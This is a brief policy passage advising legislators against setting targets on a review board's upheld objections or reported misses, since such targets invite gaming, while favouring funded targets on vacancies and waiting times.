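Legislators should be wary of setting targets for most of these measures. A board that had to uphold fewer objections could start rejecting valid ones, and a board that had to report fewer misses could repeat only its easiest tests. Targets for vacancies and waiting times are safer, provided the legislature also pays for enough evaluators to meet them.
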